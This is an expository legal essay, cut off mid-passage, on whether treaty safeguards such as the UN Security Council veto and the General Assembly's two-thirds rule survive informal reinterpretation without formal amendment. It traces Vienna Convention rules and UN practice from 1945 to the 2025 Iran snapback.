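# Whether treaty safeguards survive informal reinterpretation without formal amendment

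## How a treaty can change while its text stays the same

States create an international organisation through a constituent treaty, which sets the organisation's powers and voting rules. Most such treaties contain safeguards, which are rules that protect a minority of the members through a voting threshold, a veto or a limit on what the organisation may do. Formal amendment, which changes the text through the treaty's own procedure, is usually slow and sometimes has no realistic chance of success, so the text tends to stay the same while its meaning changes. For example, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for substantive decisions of the Security Council, yet the Council counts a resolution as adopted even if a permanent member abstains.

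In an informal reinterpretation, the members of a treaty change what they take its text to require without changing its words. This can remove a protection that a minority insisted on as a condition of joining, but it can also leave that protection intact or strengthen it. The law of treaties gives only a rough idea of which outcome to expect.

### The kinds of safeguard

A supermajority is any required share of the votes above one half. A member worried about being outvoted cares about the blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can stop a decision. In a body of 150 states with a two-thirds rule, 100 votes carry a proposal and 51 opponents defeat it. Where votes are weighted, a high enough threshold gives the largest members a veto. If the threshold is 85%, for example, one member with slightly more than 15% of the votes can defeat a proposal.

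The number of votes a two-thirds rule requires depends on which members are counted. Suppose the rule covers only members "present and voting", and 30 of the 150 abstain. Then 80 votes are enough to pass a proposal and 41 to stop it. A ruling on whether an abstainer counts as "voting" can therefore change the threshold without any amendment to the words "two-thirds".

A veto gives the same power to one state. Under consensus, a decision is adopted without a vote if no member formally objects, so whether every state has this power depends on whoever decides what counts as an objection. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the chair declared decisions adopted by consensus while Bolivia was objecting aloud. Reserved powers differ from all of these because they put some matters outside the organisation's authority, however large the majority.

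Before any voting threshold applies, someone must also classify the proposal, which determines its voting rule or legal basis. A majority that controls classification can avoid a supermajority requirement without disputing that the requirement exists.

### Who decides what the treaty means

Interpretive authority is the power to settle, in law or in fact, what a treaty means. It may belong to the members meeting in plenary, an executive board, the secretariat's lawyers, or a court. Sometimes each state acts on its own reading and waits to see whether others protest.

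The San Francisco conference of 1945 considered several ways of resolving disputes over the meaning of the UN Charter, then deliberately left out any provision for authoritative interpretation. No organ received an exclusive power to interpret the Charter, so every organ interprets it in its daily work. Mahnoush Arsanjani's report for the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, traces this history in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*.

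On Arsanjani's account, an organ's interpretation is authoritative if the membership generally accepts it, even if some members disagree, which should worry any minority. The UN Secretariat's legal advice has tended to rely on earlier practice to which members consented, so each accepted reading can be used to support later ones.

It can be hard to tell whether states are interpreting a treaty as its parties or as members of an organization. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, gives the European currency as an example. The Treaty on European Union used the name "ecu". In 1995 the governments of the 15 member states agreed to call the currency the "euro" and declared this to be the definitive interpretation of the treaty. Legal writers have treated this as an agreement among the states as parties to the treaty, although the governments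 made it while meeting within the Union.

The agreement needed for a decision depends on whether states act as parties to the treaty or as members of an organ. Parties must all agree, but if the same people act as members of an organ, its voting rule applies and may require much less. To tell the two apart, the European Court of Justice at first relied on the wording of the act in question. It later held that the label "decision of the Member States" was not enough, and looked at the decision's content and the circumstances of its adoption.

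### The Vienna rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969, contains the general rules on reading and changing treaties. Article 31 starts from good faith and the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Article 31(3) then adds two things that an interpreter must take into account:

- under (a), any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application;
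- under (b), any subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do in applying the treaty, so long as it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation".

The agreement in Article 31(3)(b) must be among all the parties. Conduct by only some of them falls under Article 32, so an interpreter may use it as a supplementary aid or ignore it.

States can agree on how to interpret a treaty without much formality. The International Law Commission adopted thirteen conclusions on the subject in 2018, and the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) took note of them without making them binding law. Under conclusion 10, the parties need a common understanding that they know of and accept, but it need not be legally binding. Not every party has to act, because silence can amount to acceptance "when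 the circumstances call for some reaction", which lawyers call acquiescence. But if states merely agree to suspend a rule for a while, or to live with a practical arrangement, they have taken no position on what the treaty means.

Inferring consent from conduct is risky. In *Second report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice*, Nolte (2014), the Commission's rapporteur, recalled a warning by Judge Fitzmaurice of the International Court of Justice. Fitzmaurice thought that member states' payment of contributions to an organisation hardly shows that they accept a legal duty to pay in every case. States go along with a practice for many reasons besides agreeing with the legal theory behind it.

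Still, practice under these rules can move the interpretation of a treaty far from its wording. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) gives several examples. The 1944 civil aviation convention does not appear to require charter flights to get permission before landing en route, but states have long demanded it, and the general view now is that the convention requires it. Diplomatic cars are immune from "execution", but police tow them when they block traffic. Medical convoys in war "shall" display the red cross or red crescent, but in Afghanistan, Germany and several allies covered the emblem because attackers were targeting marked vehicles. The Commission takes such conduct as a sign that "shall" leaves some discretion.

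Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 40 requires that every party be notified of a proposed amendment and allowed to take part in the decision, and the amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. Article 41 allows some of the parties to modify a multilateral treaty among themselves, provided the others keep their rights. Constituent treaties, which establish international organizations, usually set their own amendment rules. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including every permanent member of the Security Council, and Arsanjani considers any amendment that affects members' rights and obligations extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve.

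The form of an agreement does not always show whether it amends a treaty or reinterprets it. An agreement under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can look quite unlike the treaty it amends. In its 2010 judgment on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice was prepared to treat an "understanding" in the minutes of a river commission as binding, to the extent that both states had consented to it.

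### The article that states rejected in 1968

The Commission's draft for the Vienna conference went further. Under article 38 of the draft, subsequent practice could modify a treaty if it established the parties' agreement to do so. The conference's committee of all participating states deleted the article on 25 April 1968 by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom voted for deletion.

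The United Nations' *38th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) records the reasons, which varied. The American delegate feared that vice-consuls and third secretaries would misread a treaty and change it without their governments' knowledge. Colombia objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that a parliament that had approved a treaty should also approve any change to it. The Soviet delegate asked whose practice would count and, if the practice of only some parties was enough, how many parties it took. The Netherlands read the article to mean that states would modify a treaty if they stopped performing it for long enough.

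Guinea's delegate raised the concern most relevant to safeguards, which was that a majority of the parties to a multilateral treaty might gradually adopt a new practice while a minority still obeyed the text. The states that had complied would then suffer. He conceded that they could always withdraw, but said the whole purpose of the convention was to develop treaty relations between states.

Several delegates defended the article. Iraq's delegate, Yasseen, argued that sovereign states may change their agreements in any form they like, as long as the agreement is clear. Argentina's delegate asked what was violated if all the parties had agreed to apply a treaty differently. Austria's delegate said that practice had already modified several of his country's multilateral treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who had guided the draft through the Commission, replied that the critics were overlooking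 the article's closing words, which required the parties' agreement. The Commission had come close to writing "all the parties", and Waldock thought this wording might have calmed some of the fears.

He was probably right about that. Before the conference, members of the Asian-African legal body now known as AALCO had disagreed on the same point. Some called subsequent practice too vague a test for modifying a treaty, while others would accept the article if "parties" meant every party. But specifying every party would not remove Guinea's worry, because silence can count as agreement. A small state with few lawyers and many treaties may acquiesce by failing to notice the practice.

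France had offered a compromise that would have barred modification by practice where the treaty's provisions or the conditions of its conclusion conflicted with it. Italy read this as covering treaties with a special amendment procedure. Such a clause would have protected most constituent treaties, but it was dropped along with the article.

### Interpreting or modifying

The law remained disputed after the deletion. Many writers concluded that states had merely declined to regulate the matter at Vienna, and that customary law still allows practice to modify a treaty when that practice establishes the agreement of all the parties. The American scholar Sean Murphy is among those who disagree, arguing that informal conduct should not change a solemn treaty.

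Fifty years later the Commission was cautiously sceptical that practice can modify a treaty. Under conclusion 7, states that agree on something or adopt a practice in applying a treaty are presumed to be interpreting it, not trying to amend it. The Commission added that the possibility of modification by practice "has not been generally recognized". But it left the customary rules on amendment untouched, so it did not entirely rule out such modification.

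The case law is divided on this. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body refused any interpretation that would modify an obligation. States had written into the dispute rules that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite approach to the death penalty, which the text of the European Convention expressly permits. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010), it observed that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the penalty in all circumstances, and that all but three of the signatories had ratified it. The court found this, together with a consistent moratorium, "strongly indicative" that the Convention had changed, even though a few states had not signed or ratified the protocol.

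The International Court of Justice has avoided a firm position on whether the parties' practice can modify a treaty. In a boundary case between Cameroon and Nigeria, it said that a change of treaty title through acquiescence "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law". In a 2009 case about navigation rights, it accepted that practice can lead to "a departure from the original intent" by tacit agreement. According to the International Law Commission, however, the Court had never explicitly found that practice had modified a particular treaty. It has instead adopted readings that match the parties' practice but are hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the text.

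The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. There is good evidence that practice regularly changes what treaties require, and diplomats admit this more openly outside court than in it. Courts, however, are generally unwilling to say that practice can modify a treaty. Israel's delegate told the 1968 conference that the distinction between interpreting a treaty and modifying it was sound in theory but made little difference in practice, and later cases mostly support his view.

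For a protected minority, though, it matters whether a change is classed as a modification or an interpretation. If it is a modification, the member can point to the amendment clause, to its own parliament and to the argument that states should not circumvent amendment procedures informally, which the Commission sees as gaining weight. If it is only an interpretation, the member loses those defences. The presumption in conclusion 7 restrains informal change in one sense, but it also gives everyone a reason to present a large change as an interpretation, where the Commission accepts that the parties' room for manoeuvre may extend beyond the ordinary meaning of the text.

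### When the treaty creates an organisation

The rules are looser still for constituent treaties. Conclusion 12 applies Articles 31 and 32 to them as to any other treaty, and recognises that an organisation's practice may express its members' agreement. It also provides that the organisation's own practice "may contribute" to interpretation, and allows for any special rules the organisation has. A resolution or an organ's regular practice can therefore carry some interpretive weight even when not every party agrees, though the conclusion does not specify how much.

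An institution's powers, like its voting rules, can change without an amendment to the treaty text. The International Court of Justice noted that the states around Lake Chad had given their joint basin commission tasks that the treaty texts had not originally provided for. This is an easy case because no one seems to have objected.

Arsanjani's report for the Institut finds that some interpretations by organs of international organisations amount to de facto amendment, and that the controls on them are in practice absent or ineffective. The International Court of Justice can give only an advisory opinion, and only when the organisation asks for one. The wording of Articles 31 and 32 does not seem to have restrained organisations after 1969 either. In her view, the real check is internal, because an organisation depends on its members' cooperation and will fall apart if it interprets its treaty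 abusively.

That check protects some members much better than others. A state whose money or territory the organisation needs can threaten to leave and expect a hearing, while a small state's departure may pass almost unnoticed. However, Arsanjani reports that organisations have been careful with provisions that specifically limit their competence, and she gives the example that restricting members' rights would take a formal amendment of the Charter. If organisations are generally this careful, a safeguard written as an explicit prohibition should last longer than one that depends on a loose word such as "important" or "concurring".

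In any particular case, it helps to ask who made the change, by what majority, and who could have stopped it. An organ acting under its own voting rule needs fewer consents than the parties acting as parties, and a secretariat lawyer may need none at first. The majority matters most when it was smaller than the one the safeguard itself required. A state might have been able to stop the change by a vote, a lawsuit, a refusal to pay or a timely objection. A state that objected and lost has at least kept its legal position, while one that could have objected but said nothing may have accepted the new reading.

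## The Security Council veto

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat in 1991), the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, non-procedural decisions need "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The same sentence adds that in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The voting rule lets any permanent member block a decision it opposes, but the duty to abstain protects other states by preventing a permanent member from blocking such a settlement decision when it is a party to the dispute. In practice, the Council has loosened the voting rule slightly and has almost entirely stopped applying the duty to abstain.

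The strongest states made the veto a condition of joining. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, argues that who held the veto and what it covered could easily have been different. France signalled before the 1945 conference that it would not take a permanent seat. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, wanted a veto even over whether the Council could discuss a subject, until Stalin gave way on 6 June. But James thinks there would have been no United Nations without vetoes for the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates to show them what defeating the veto would mean.

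### How abstention stopped being a veto

The plainest meaning of "concurring votes" is votes in favour, as Arsanjani notes. On that reading, a permanent member blocks a decision by abstaining. The Council departed from this reading almost at once, adopting resolution 4 (1946), on Franco's Spain, on 29 April 1946 while the Soviet Union abstained. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, explained that a vote against would have prevented its adoption, and asked the Council not to treat his abstention as a precedent.

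*Article 27*, the United Nations' own record of Security Council practice, lists 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained. Presidents of the Council ruled that such decisions were valid, and each of the five permanent members said the same at some point.

Abstention let the permanent members oppose a resolution without vetoing it. In August 1947 France opposed a call for a ceasefire between the Netherlands and Indonesia and doubted that the Council had any authority over the matter, but it abstained so as not to obstruct the Council's work. The Syrian President of the Council remarked that it was by then settled "jurisprudence" that an abstention was not a veto. Fifteen months earlier, Gromyko had said that abstaining set no precedent.

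Some elected members objected. Argentina's delegate complained in 1948 that abstention was a way of concealing the veto. He did not mind if the permanent members gave up their privilege, but he wanted them to do it openly. Argentina objected again in March 1949, when the Council recommended Israel's admission by nine votes to one, with the United Kingdom abstaining. Its delegate said that the resolution lacked the support of the five permanent members and that the Council could not invent principles to modify the Charter. Egypt's delegate also had doubts. The Soviet delegate answered them, defending both the established practice and a decision that the Western powers wanted. Nobody formally challenged the President's ruling. Later that month, after a permanent member had abstained on the trusteeship for Japan's former Pacific islands, Egypt's delegate asked whether the Council could change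 the Charter through its own case law when the Charter had an amendment procedure.

The doubts then faded. In 1990 China abstained on resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and Arsanjani found no state that questioned the resolution's validity because of the abstention.

The permanent members themselves chose not to treat abstention as a veto, and they lost little by this change because each can still block any substantive decision by voting against it. The change reduced protection for states that had counted on every decision having the active support of all five, above all any state that the Council might act against. Those states had no vote on the change unless they happened to be on the Council.

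### South Africa's objection

In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal, and in resolution 284 it asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed for other states. Two permanent members abstained on the request. South Africa argued that the resolution therefore lacked the concurring votes required by Article 27(3), and that the Court had no valid question to answer.

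In a single paragraph of *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that a permanent member's voluntary abstention prevents the Council from adopting a resolution. The Court relied on a long record of presidential rulings and positions taken by Council members, "in particular its permanent members", which had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adoption. It reasoned that abstaining does not signal an objection, since a permanent member that wants to block a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". It also held that UN members had generally accepted the procedure, which was evidence of "a general practice of that Organization".

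The Court gave little reasoning for its conclusion. It did not explain how an abstention can be a concurring vote in the ordinary sense of the words, or ask whether every party to the Charter had agreed to the practice, which is the test for subsequent practice under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention. Because it attributed the practice to the organisation, it needed to show only general acceptance and did not have to answer the old objections of Argentina and Egypt. Arsanjani calls the passage obiter, meaning that the decision did not depend on it. That seems doubtful, since the Court had to rule on the objection about abstentions before it could give an opinion.

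The Court had a better argument in the amendment to Article 27 that came into force in 1965, but it mentioned the amendment only in passing. The amendment raised the required vote from seven to nine because the Council was growing from eleven members to fifteen. States already knew how the Council treated abstentions, yet they rewrote the sentence containing "concurring votes" without changing those words, and the practice continued.

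The amendment also gave the informal reading more effect, although its text did not mention abstention. The old Council had six elected members and a resolution needed seven votes, so at least one permanent member had to vote in favour. The new Council has ten elected members and a resolution needs nine votes, so it can pass even if all five permanent members abstain.

Lawyers still disagree about whether to call this practice a modification of the Charter or an interpretation of it. A 1991 UN Secretariat memorandum reported a widely held view among writers that it is a genuine case of "de facto modification", while the Court spoke only of interpretation.

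### The empty chair

The rule on absence has a more contentious history because one permanent member fought it. In 1946 the Soviet Union stayed away while the Council discussed the Red Army's presence in northern Iran. The Dutch delegate argued that the Charter could not have been meant to let a state block a resolution by leaving the room. The British delegate saw no real difference between a member who is absent and one who attends and abstains.

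Whether the Council could act while a permanent member was absent mattered far more in 1950. The Soviet Union had boycotted the Council since January because the government in Taipei still held China's seat. During the boycott, the Council found that North Korea had broken the peace, recommended military help for the South and set up a unified command. The Soviet Union protested in writing, and again in person when it returned on 1 August, that a Council without two of its lawful permanent members was not the Security Council. Other members replied that the Council already treated absence like abstention in practice and that every permanent member present had concurred.

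The Soviet objection failed. On Arsanjani's account, the other four permanent members and the presidential rulings established the practice of not treating absence as a veto. No permanent member has tried a boycott since. So not every change to the veto had the agreement of all five members. They agreed on abstention, but on absence four of them in effect outvoted the fifth. The Soviet Union lost only the ability to block a resolution by staying away, since it could still attend and vote against it.

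### Who decides what is procedural

Article 27(2) lets any nine members decide "procedural matters", with no veto. The Charter does not define the phrase, so the reach of the veto depends on which matters are classified as procedural. James recounts that smaller states, worried about this at San Francisco, sent the great powers 23 questions, one of which asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural. The great powers replied that the problem would seldom arise, but that if it did, the veto would apply to that decision too.

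This gave each permanent member a double veto. It could vote first against calling a proposal procedural and then against the proposal itself. The Soviet Union did this in May 1948 to stop a sub-committee from hearing evidence on the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia.

In September 1950 the Taipei government, which then held China's seat, tried and failed to veto an invitation to a representative of Beijing. The invitation received seven votes in favour, then enough for a procedural decision. China's delegate insisted that the matter was substantive and that his negative vote had defeated it, but the Council's President ruled that it was procedural. The delegate said the ruling exceeded the President's powers and offered to take it to the International Court of Justice. The President treated this as a challenge to his ruling and put it to a vote. No member voted for or against the challenge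 or abstained, and he concluded that his ruling stood.

The Council has gradually come to treat more matters as procedural than the great powers intended in 1945. According to the United Nations record, members did not dispute the agenda, the order of business or adjournments, but they disagreed over invitations, fact-finding bodies and referrals to the General Assembly. In April 1949 the Assembly tried to settle the matter by recommending a list of decisions to treat as procedural. Four permanent members supported the list, but the Soviet Union did not, and that October the five reported that they could not agree.

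A ruling by the President thus removes a marginal part of the veto without the holder's consent. The President defeated the double veto in 1950, when hardly any member wanted to overrule him and the holder was isolated in the dispute. It would be rash to infer that a President could successfully rule that a vote on military force is procedural.

### The duty to abstain

The final clause of Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, and was meant to stop states from judging their own cases. It applies only to decisions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, and under one related provision on regional arrangements. A permanent member may still vote on sanctions or force under Chapter VII, even when it is the target. The abstention requirement is the only limit in the text on who may cast a veto.

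The duty to abstain applies only if someone finds that there is a dispute, that the decision falls under Chapter VI, and that a given member is a party. This became a problem in February 1946, within weeks of the Council's first meeting, when Syria and Lebanon complained about British and French troops on their soil. Some members wanted to treat the existence of a dispute as a procedural question, because otherwise a permanent member could veto the finding and escape the duty. One permanent member replied that the Council could not decide the point without judging the substance. France and the United Kingdom denied that there was a dispute but offered to abstain voluntarily, and the Council went ahead "without taking any formal decision on the question of the voting rules".

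Members often reworded drafts until they could pass without a vote, or withdrew them in favour of a summary by the Council President. Some abstained but said they were not doing so under Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes. In 1947, when the Council considered the mining of British warships off Albania, the United Kingdom voted on whether to create a fact-finding sub-committee but did not take part in later votes on the case. In 1951 Egypt argued that five Council members, three of them permanent, had to abstain on a complaint about Suez Canal shipping because they had made the same complaint themselves. The five answered that only Egypt and Israel were parties, and that the Council would be unable to act if every interested state had to abstain. Egypt, which was not on the Council, found no member to sponsor its request for an advisory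 opinion, and all five voted for the resolution on the complaint.

The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain from voting later fell into disuse. Lawyers usually cite Argentina's refusal to vote in 1960, on its complaint about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann, as the last clear case of compliance. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its own invasion of Ukraine.

The Namibia opinion made the duty to abstain harder to revive. South Africa had also argued that the members in dispute with it should have abstained. The International Court of Justice replied that the duty applies only if the Council has first determined that a dispute exists and that particular members are parties to it. The Council had listed Namibia as a "situation", and South Africa had not objected at the time. This is a reasonable answer to South Africa, which had raised the point late. But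 if the Council must first make a finding, and the permanent member concerned can veto it, that member has to abstain only if it chooses to.

States stopped invoking the words "shall abstain", although no one ever reinterpreted them to mean "may vote", and this made the veto stronger. The states that lost out were mostly outside the Council and could not force a ruling there or, as Egypt found, get a question to the Court.

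### Going round the veto

The boldest attempt to get around the veto expanded the powers of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and left Article 27 unchanged. In 1950 the Soviet Union was back in the Council and could block further decisions on Korea. On 3 November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the resolution allows the Assembly to meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures, including armed force in cases of aggression or a breach of the peace.

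The sponsors relied mainly on the word "primary" in Article 24, which gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security. They took it to imply that some other body had a secondary responsibility. Article 12 forbids the Assembly to make recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but they read this as a rule about timing, which stops applying once the Council is deadlocked. Few of them claimed that the drafters had meant this. Syria's delegate, who supported the resolution, said that no delegation at San Francisco had thought of the Assembly using armed force. Sweden's delegate said that the Assembly had exceeded the letter of the Charter in earlier cases and that this was a happy development. The Soviet Union and four allies called the resolution illegal.

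At first the new route worked quite well. In 1951 the Assembly declared that China had committed aggression in Korea and recommended an embargo on war materials, which about forty-five countries observed. In 1956 France and the United Kingdom blocked the Council over Suez. The Council then called an emergency session of the Assembly despite their votes against it, which it could do because it treated the call as procedural. The Assembly created the first UN peacekeeping force, and the invading armies withdrew.

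But Suez was unusual in that the United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side. Arsanjani cites the American scholar Michael Reisman for the view that this explains the success. The Secretary-General also took care to limit the precedent. The force could enter a country only with its government's consent, and states remained free to ignore the Assembly's recommendations.

### The states that refused to pay

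Opponents could also resist such forces by refusing to pay for them. Article 17 requires members to bear "the expenses of the Organization" in shares set by the Assembly. The Soviet Union refused to contribute to the Suez force or to the larger Congo operation that began in 1960, arguing that only the Council could authorise and finance military forces. France refused to pay for the Congo operation.

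The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were expenses of the organisation. In the Certain Expenses opinion of July 1962, the Court held by nine votes to five that they were. It accepted that the Council's responsibility for peace and security is primary but not exclusive. It also held that only the Council can require enforcement by coercive action against an aggressor, and that the peacekeeping forces were lawful because they were not enforcement of that kind. The opinion therefore approved part of the new route while confirming that the Council's strongest power was still subject to the veto.

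The Assembly accepted the opinion, but the two governments still refused to pay. Article 19 appears to impose an automatic penalty, since a member whose arrears equal two full years of contributions "shall have no vote in the General Assembly". When the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union had passed that limit and France was about to. The United States wanted the article applied, and the Soviet Union threatened to leave the organisation.

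The Assembly responded by avoiding votes for a whole session. It found out privately what members would accept and then adopted it without objection, so that nobody had to rule on whether the Soviet Union could vote. Albania forced one ballot in February 1965, on whether to continue this way, and the other members treated it as not raising the question of Article 19. In August the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that the United States would no longer insist on the penalty and that it reserved the same freedom to withhold money for activities it opposed. The Assembly resumed normal voting that autumn and agreed not to raise Article 19 over the two operations.

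The majority lost even though it had the text of Article 19, an advisory opinion and the votes. The Soviet Union and France prevailed because the organisation needed to keep them as members. A small state with the same arrears and legal theory would presumably have lost its vote. Since then the Security Council, where the veto applies, has created the UN's major peacekeeping forces, and the Assembly has not used Uniting for Peace to set one up.

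### The Assembly since 2022

Emergency sessions of the General Assembly came back into heavy use after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia used its veto, the Council voted to call one. Russia voted against it but could not block it because the vote was procedural. On 2 March the Assembly demanded Russia's withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. It has since also held emergency sessions on Gaza, where the United States had used its veto.

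In April 2022 the Assembly adopted the Veto Initiative, a standing procedure proposed by Liechtenstein and co-sponsored by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation. *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter* (Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman, 2024) treats both devices as "nonamendment reform". It describes four stages: a crisis exposes a gap, someone proposes a new reading of the Charter, states argue until they share an interpretation, and practice consolidates it. The paper counts nine such episodes in UN history. It also mentions the Syrian civil war, where no proposal emerged and nothing changed.

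Some suggest that pressure from the Assembly's debates on Gaza probably helped the Council pass two ceasefire resolutions. This may be true, but it is hard to test because Washington was under many other pressures at the time. The Assembly can condemn an invasion and recommend sanctions, and its votes may help governments that want to act justify doing so. But it cannot oblige any state to impose sanctions, or authorise force against a state in a way that binds the others to accept it. The Veto Initiative makes a permanent member explain its veto in public, but the veto remains just as effective.

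Hathaway and colleagues go further, proposing that a state should automatically lose various benefits of membership if the Assembly or an expert body finds that it has used force unlawfully. The Assembly could probably impose the milder penalties, such as the loss of committee seats. The Charter leaves much less room for the most severe penalty, suspension from the organisation, because Article 5 allows it only on the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member can veto. In 1950 the International Court of Justice concluded that the Assembly could not admit new members without such a recommendation.

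### Snapback: a veto that restores sanctions

Security Council resolution 2231, adopted in 2015, allowed a single permanent member to restore UN sanctions on Iran by using its veto. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme, and the resolution lifted the sanctions in return. The Western states feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The resolution therefore allowed any "participant State" in the agreement to notify the Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Unless that resolution passed, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism known as snapback.

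The definition of "participant State" in resolution 2231 therefore determined who could trigger snapback. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement through a memorandum whose title referred to "ceasing" American participation. In August 2020 his government nevertheless triggered snapback, arguing that the resolution listed the United States by name as a participant and that nobody had amended the list. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members replied that a state that had left the agreement could not use the snapback procedure.

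The United States had a respectable case on the text alone, but the Council did not act on it. Indonesia, the Council's President for August, said it could take no further action because the members disagreed, and Niger took the same position in September. No one put the required draft to a vote, so the United States had nothing to veto. It declared the sanctions restored, but almost every other government continued to act as if they were not. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

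France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Because they had never left the agreement, Iran, Russia and China challenged their conduct instead, arguing that the three had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's dispute procedure, and so had lost the right to complain. This time the Council President, South Korea, put forward the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September it received only four votes, five short of the nine required, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

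The veto did not work as designed in either dispute, because the process never reached a vote in 2020 and there was no majority to overcome in 2025. Both times, the practical question was whether the Council's presidency and the UN Secretariat would treat the notification as valid. The drafters had protected the outcome against a hostile vote but had not specified who would decide whether the procedure had begun.

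### What the permanent members lost and kept

So much of this happened informally because the Charter is hard to amend. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members and then ratification, which any permanent member can block. Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter, but any changes it proposes need the same ratifications. Only three sets of amendments have passed, and none reduced the veto.

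A permanent member can block a Charter amendment by refusing to ratify it, but not by voting against it in the General Assembly. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council, China was the only permanent member to vote in favour, and France and the Soviet Union voted against. All five had nevertheless ratified the amendment by August 1965, under pressure from the many new states that decolonisation had brought into the organisation.

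In practice, the permanent members can no longer block a decision by abstaining or being absent, and they have lost some control over which questions count as procedural. They no longer have a monopoly on collective recommendations about war and peace, but they can still prevent binding sanctions, the authorisation of force, the admission or suspension of a member, and any amendment that would remove these powers. The duty to abstain from votes on their own disputes remains in the Charter but has effectively lapsed.

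## The General Assembly's two-thirds rule

Every member of the General Assembly has one vote and none has a veto, so states that expect to lose a vote depend on Article 18 of the Charter for protection. Article 18(2) requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for decisions on "important questions". These include recommendations on international peace and security, elections to the UN's councils, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, the trusteeship system, and the budget. Under Article 18(3), a simple majority decides everything else, including whether to add categories to the two-thirds list.

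Members who abstain do not count as voting. If 100 members vote for or against a proposal, 34 opponents can defeat it when the question is important, but 50 are needed otherwise. Much of the protection therefore depends on how the question is classified. A simple majority of the Assembly decides whether a question is important, whereas in the Security Council the great powers claimed a veto over whether a matter was procedural.

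In law this power is limited. According to a United Nations legal memorandum of December 1977, the Assembly cannot change the majorities the Charter requires, either in its rules of procedure or for a single occasion, but it may decide by simple majority that a question needs two-thirds. A simple majority can therefore add to the list in Article 18(2) but cannot remove anything from it. In practice, however, a simple majority can also find that a proposal falls outside a listed category, and no other body can overrule that finding.

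### China's seat from 1961 to 1970

In 1949 the Communists won China's civil war and set up the People's Republic of China in Beijing. The defeated government of the Republic of China moved to Taipei but kept China's seat at the UN. Through the 1950s the United States persuaded the Assembly each year to postpone deciding who should hold the seat. As newly independent states joined, postponement became harder to win, so in December 1961 the United States and four allies instead introduced a resolution declaring that any proposal to change China's representation was an important question. It passed by 61 votes to 34, with 7 abstentions.

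That was 64% of the votes cast, so the resolution would have failed the two-thirds test it imposed on others. Later votes to keep the requirement also fell short of two-thirds. The UN General Assembly's *Representation of China in the United Nations* (1968) reaffirmed it by 73 votes to 47. Records collected by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, show a vote of 71 to 48 in 1969. The vote in 1970 was 66 to 52.

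On 20 November 1970 Beijing's supporters won a simple majority for the first time, by 51 votes to 49 with 25 abstentions, but they lost because they needed 67 of the 100 votes cast. This was the only year in which the two-thirds rule clearly kept Taipei in the seat, because every earlier proposal to seat Beijing had failed to win even a simple majority. The 1970 vote may slightly overstate Beijing's support, since a government that expected the proposal to fail could vote for it and annoy Washington with little risk.

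### The votes of 25 October 1971

By 1971 the United States accepted that Beijing would enter the UN but wanted to keep a seat for Taipei. It co-sponsored a draft that would have given Beijing the Security Council seat and both governments a place in the Assembly. It also narrowed the classification motion so that it would require a two-thirds majority only for a proposal that would deprive the Republic of China of representation. The rival draft, which Albania introduced for 23 states, proposed to seat Beijing and "expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taipei's leader.

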